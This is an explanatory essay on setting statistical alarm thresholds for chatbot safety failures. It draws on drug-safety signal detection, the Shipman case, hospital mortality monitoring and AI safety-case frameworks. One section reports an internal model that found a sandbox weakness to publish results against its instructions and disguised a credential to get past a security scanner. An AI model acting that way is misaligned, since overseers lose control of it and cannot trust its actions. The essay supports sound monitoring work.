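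No random sample of practical size can reliably measure a rise of 0.008 percentage points. The team would have to grade about 37,500 conversations just to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure at a rate of 0.008%. For severe harms, a better rule is to start a review after any confirmed failure, and to have classifiers score every conversation to help people find failures.

The margin for a pre-release test can be much larger because the test consists of hard cases. If one in 1,000 live conversations resembles the test cases, and failures happen only in those conversations, an 8-point rise in the test corresponds to a 0.008-point rise in use. The developer has to estimate that proportion from real conversations to say how much harm a 15-point gap like Cisco's represents.

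### Thresholds in drug safety

Medicine has used published alarm thresholds for decades. In Britain, people report suspected drug reactions through the Yellow Card scheme. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, proposed a rule for finding unrecognised hazards in these reports. The proportional reporting ratio is

share of reports on this drug that mention the reaction ÷ share of reports on all drugs that mention it.

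If 6 of a drug's 200 reports (3%) mention liver injury, compared with 1% of reports on all drugs, the ratio is 3. Under the rule, this is a signal if there are at least three cases, the ratio is at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic, which measures how poorly chance explains the difference, is at least 4. The example meets all three conditions.

For 15 newly marketed drugs, the rule produced 481 signals. Of these, 70% were known reactions, 13% were probably due to the patients' underlying disease, and 17%, or about 82, needed further evaluation. The known reactions show that the rule can find real effects, but they gave the reviewers nothing new to act on. A chatbot team would save time by keeping a list of known weaknesses and checking each alarm against it.

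Requiring an observed ratio of at least 2 would miss a true ratio of exactly 2 about half the time, however many reports there are. The European Medicines Agency says in its guideline that a limit on the lower confidence bound worked better alone than with an added limit on the ratio itself. It also recommends reducing false positives by requiring more reports, not a higher ratio. A multi-turn trigger could likewise require a minimum number of failures and a lower confidence bound above the acceptable rate.

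The comparison with drug reports has limits. Nobody knows how many people took a drug without reporting anything, so the reporting ratio compares shares of reports, not risks. A developer with its own logs can grade a random sample and estimate the failure rate directly. Reporting ratios suit user complaints better, because there the developer has the same problem as the drug regulator.

### The Shipman data

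Harold Shipman was an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. In 2003, Spiegelhalter and three colleagues published a study of sequential tests on data from Shipman's practice and from heart surgery in Bristol. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) cites this study and says that a running comparison of observed and expected deaths could in theory have detected Shipman at the end of 1985, after he had killed 64 people but 13 years before his arrest. Nobody was collecting the necessary data at the time.

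A test chosen after the culprit is known also gives little evidence of how many innocent doctors it would flag. To find out, researchers at Imperial College London applied a similar chart to 1,009 family doctors for 1993 to 1999. Twelve crossed the threshold, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. At the same rate, monitoring all 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales would have put about 300 innocent ones under suspicion.

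The researchers had already adjusted for patients' ages and allowed for differences between practices that the data did not capture. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend using such charts for screening, followed by a cautious investigation in several stages.

False alarms do much less harm with chatbots than with doctors, because they lead to reading transcripts rather than suspecting an innocent person of murder, so a developer can accept a lower threshold. A developer can also run the old and new models on the same messages, a comparison hospitals can't make with patients. However, chatbot failures are harder to count than deaths because they have to be graded. Users can also tell each other how to make a chatbot fail, and a working attack can spread online within days, which leaves less time for an investigation in stages.

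Another medical study, *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, stated the error rates it accepted. It tested Massachusetts hospitals for a doubling of the odds of death after heart bypass surgery, with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 10% chance of missing a real doubling. Over 83 hospital-years, the test raised six alarms at three hospitals, while the state's public reports had identified five cases at two hospitals. The state's classification is also statistical, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the extra alarm was false.

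### Testing the rule on known cases

Before relying on a rule, a team can test it on past versions of its model. The team first uses incident reports and earlier reviews to decide which versions had a real problem. It then applies the rule to the data available at the time and records which problems the rule would have caught and when.

The European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) tested a threshold for detecting drug reactions against regulators' past decisions. The rule flagged a reaction when there were at least three reports and the lower 95% confidence bound for the reporting ratio was above 1. During the study period, regulators added 405 important reactions to the information on 191 products. The rule would have flagged 217 of them (53.6%) earlier than the regulators did and 79 later, and it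 missed 109. It also produced 1,561 signals that needed assessment, or 7.2 for every reaction flagged earlier.

Among the reactions found earlier, the average gain was 2.45 years. Seven assessments seem a reasonable amount of work for that gain, but the average excludes the 188 reactions that the rule found late or not at all. The European Medicines Agency concluded that regulators should use the rule to supplement their established methods.

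A developer will have far fewer past problems to test with. If the rule catches four out of four, its true detection rate could still be as low as 47%. The developer should also set some model versions aside for testing, because it is easy to tune a threshold to catch known problems.

Next, the team measures false alarms by comparing an unchanged model with itself. It can draw two random sets of conversations from one version's results, apply the rule as if the sets came from different versions, and repeat this 1,000 times. A rule with a 5% false-alarm rate should fire about 50 times. The team should also run the full test several times on the same model, because random draws from one test don't include differences between test days, such as a server fault or a change in the simulated users.

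To measure power and delay, the team deliberately introduces faults of known size. One convenient fault is removing the system prompt. Claude Fable 5.1's multi-turn failure rate on suicide and self-harm was 6% with the chat site's prompt and 40% without it. Any useful rule should detect such a large change. For a harder test, the team can remove the prompt from only one in ten simulated conversations, which raises the overall rate to 9.4%. Distinguishing that from 6% takes about 760 conversations per arm. The team should introduce faults only in conversations with simulated users. Unexpected faults may be harder to detect than these deliberate ones.

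The team then writes down the rule, including the sample size, the grader, the deadline for a review and who may overrule an alarm. Someone outside the release team should keep a dated copy. In its guideline, the European Medicines Agency asks for a decision process that is, as far as possible, specified in advance, validated and fully documented. It also advises organisations to measure performance on their own database and to repeat the measurement as the data change. A chatbot team could repeat its measurements every six months and whenever it replaces the grader. If the team changes the threshold only at those times, nobody can raise it to dismiss an inconvenient alarm.

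### From more sampling to restriction

With a single threshold, the team can only do nothing or respond in full. Several thresholds let it respond to weak evidence with actions that take little staff time and reserve the more demanding ones for strong evidence. The table applies the cost rule with a base rate of 2% and counts a missed rise as 200 staff hours.

| Action | Cost if unnecessary | Act when P exceeds | Likelihood ratio needed |
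|---|---|---|---|
| Grade more conversations | 10 hours | 4.8% | 2.45 |
| Human review | 40 hours | 17% | 9.8 |
| Restrict or withdraw the model | 2,000 hours | 91% | 490 |

If missing a rise meant losing 20,000 hours instead, a likelihood ratio of 4.9 would be enough to restrict the model. A review would be worthwhile even without signs of a problem, which supports scheduled reviews for the most serious harms. The calculation compares each action with doing nothing and assumes that every action prevents the harm equally well, although more grading prevents harm only if it leads to another action.

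A restriction can also be partial. While the review is under way, the developer could limit the length of conversations on one topic, send those conversations to an older model, or return to an earlier system prompt. The developer needs less evidence to justify a less disruptive restriction.

### What a review examines

*National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) describes statistical alarms long used for English hospitals. Each month, a system at Imperial College London checks deaths in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at every acute hospital trust. It raises an alert when deaths cross a threshold set to give a 0.1% chance of a false alarm over 12 months.

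With 122 groups at about 154 trusts, that limit allows roughly 19 false alarms a year. The system produced about 90 alerts a year between 2007 and 2016, so chance should explain only about a fifth of them.

The national regulator pursued 154 of the 204 alerts that Cecil and colleagues examined in detail. The hospitals found care that could be improved in 69% of these cases and problems with the coding of records in half, often both. In 13%, they found nothing to improve or attributed the alert only to an unusual mix of patients. In 25%, they thought failings might have affected patients' outcomes.

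The 69% cannot be read as the share of alerts that were correct, because there was no comparison group without an alert. A typical review covered the notes of 24 patients, and reviewers might find something to improve in 24 sets of notes from any hospital. A chatbot team can avoid this problem by having reviewers read, say, 50 conversations from the alarm period and 50 from a quiet period, without knowing which is which. If they find serious failures in 20 of the first set and 18 of the second, they have found a problem, but it probably did not cause the alarm.

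The hospital findings also suggest checking the records and the grader first, then the mix of users and topics, and only then the model and its system prompt. The review should also establish how many people got harmful answers and how serious those answers were, since it can uncover a severe failure even if the trend that triggered it was a false alarm. Finally, someone has to decide what to do and record the reasons.

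A trigger needs a deadline for the review as much as it needs a threshold. After deaths at hospitals crossed the threshold, a letter took a median of 15 weeks to go out, and investigations that included case notes took a median of about a year. If the response to a chatbot's failures were as slow, a statistical test that needed a few hundred fewer conversations would make little difference.

### Thresholds based on response time

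*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes the response time in the threshold. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, the developer argues that its safeguards keep the expected harm from misuse below a threshold T, such as a number of deaths per year or an amount of financial damage.

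The developer pays a red team, people who try to get past the safeguards, and records how much time they need to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. Experts estimate how many inexperienced people attempt the harm each year, how long they are willing to spend, and how likely they are to succeed. The expected harm is then

attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success.

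If an attempt would take 20 days without safeguards, and getting past the safeguards takes another 60, a person needs 80 days for the same chance of success. Fewer people persist that long, so the average chance of success falls. A model that complies after a few more messages adds only minutes to the attempt, which is why multi-turn failures are relevant to the calculation.

The developer releases the model only if the estimated harm is below T, and the red team continues its work after release. If the forecast shows the harm rising towards T, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary but check it by simulating a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards and measuring how long the harm takes to exceed T. In their example it takes three months, so a one-month response is fast enough.

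The same reasoning gives a useful condition for any trigger:

detection delay + response time < time until the harm becomes unacceptable.

For a statistical monitor, the team knows the first term from its planted faults. The condition fails for harms that a single conversation can cause, because the team can't finish a review in time. Clymer and colleagues also leave fast-moving harms as an open problem.

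They describe their risk model as a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters. Cautious estimates help avoid missing a danger, but too much caution, they warn, could lead to "crying wolf" and burden developers unnecessarily. The proposal's main advantage is that a critic can dispute each estimate separately and see how far the threshold moves.

### A pause without a statistical alarm

OpenAI's July 2026 account shows that a developer may not need a statistic to act. OpenAI had instructed its long-running internal model to post an experiment's results only on Slack. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published the results on GitHub, as directed in the benchmark's instructions. In another case, it disguised a credential to get past a security scanner. OpenAI paused internal access because of incidents like these.

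This is consistent with the cost rule. If an acceptable model would break out of its sandbox in one session in 100,000 and a faulty one in one session in 100, a single confirmed case has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, which is more than the 490 needed for a restriction in the table above. OpenAI says earlier models stopped at such obstacles, so the event was probably very unusual for an acceptable model.

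An incident rule still has to define which events count. Otherwise, people may explain away each event separately, especially when every step looks acceptable by itself. The rule also works only if someone notices the incident, and a developer watches a small internal release much more closely than millions of private conversations.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. OpenAI did not publish counts, so outsiders can't calculate the detection rate. The replays were also imperfect because the model did not always attempt the same action.

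The new monitor can pause a session, and the user can resume it if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version cautious and later tuned it to interrupt people less often. Starting with a low threshold made sense here because a false alarm delayed a user by only a few minutes.

### What rules and company frameworks demand

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is one way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Following it is voluntary, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose AI took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission was to start enforcing them a year later. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and it treats evaluation as a task that continues throughout a model's life.

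According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), under Measure 4.2 developers base decisions about development, release and use on whether these risks are acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers have to define measurable risk tiers in advance, based on a model's capabilities, but choose which level of risk is acceptable. They also have to run lighter evaluations at what the law firm Gilbert + Tobin calls "appropriate trigger points". METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a template for such a framework, with safety margins and trigger points during development and deployment.

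The code therefore requires developers to fix a rule in advance but sets no threshold for multi-turn failures. A developer could use a multi-turn trigger to help meet its obligations, but it would have to choose and justify the threshold itself.

The Future of Life Institute compares the code with the companies' own frameworks as they stood in November 2025, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These frameworks mainly address severe risks from advanced capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. None appears to set a threshold for the failure rate over a whole conversation. Anthropic has since updated its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

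In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published two relevant reports. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend stating the statistical model behind a test result explicitly. They use mixed models, which separate the sources of variation in the results and estimate how difficult each test item is. For a multi-turn test, such a model could take the form

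log odds of failure = average + effect of model version + effect of turn + prompt effect + conversation effect.

The last two terms vary at random between prompts and between conversations. If most of the variation is between prompts, the tester should add new prompts instead of repeating old ones.

The second report, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), covers monitoring after release. It draws on a literature review and workshops with practitioners, who repeatedly asked for guidance on methods, and sets out categories of monitoring and open questions. NIST presents it as an overview of gaps, not as a standard, so a developer can't defend a multi-turn threshold by saying that NIST prescribed it.

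### The case for a simple fixed rule

A cost calculation can look more objective than it is, because the team has to guess the cost of a missed rise, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to guess low. Halving the guess doubles the likelihood ratio needed for an alarm. An outsider may struggle to notice a low guess in a long calculation but can easily check whether a company followed a rule such as "review if at least 16 of 100 conversations fail".

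Simple rules also make results comparable between versions, and staff can apply them without a statistician. The drug-safety rule needs only a count, a ratio and a standard test, and Evans and colleagues note that the ratios are easy to calculate and interpret.

The exact threshold may also matter less than it seems. In the earlier monitoring example, raising the alarm threshold tenfold delays detection of a rise from 2% to 4% by only about 290 conversations. For a team that grades 1,000 conversations a week, a tenfold disagreement about the costs would therefore change the detection time by about two days.

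That holds for a large and lasting rise, but not for a small test before release, where a stricter threshold can turn a likely detection into a likely miss. One simple number also can't suit both insults and encouragement of self-harm, whose margins differed by a factor of 300 in the example above. A developer can instead publish a simple rule for each severity level, with the false-alarm rate and power it measured for each. The developer then uses the cost calculation to explain the published numbers and does not redo it when an alarm goes off.
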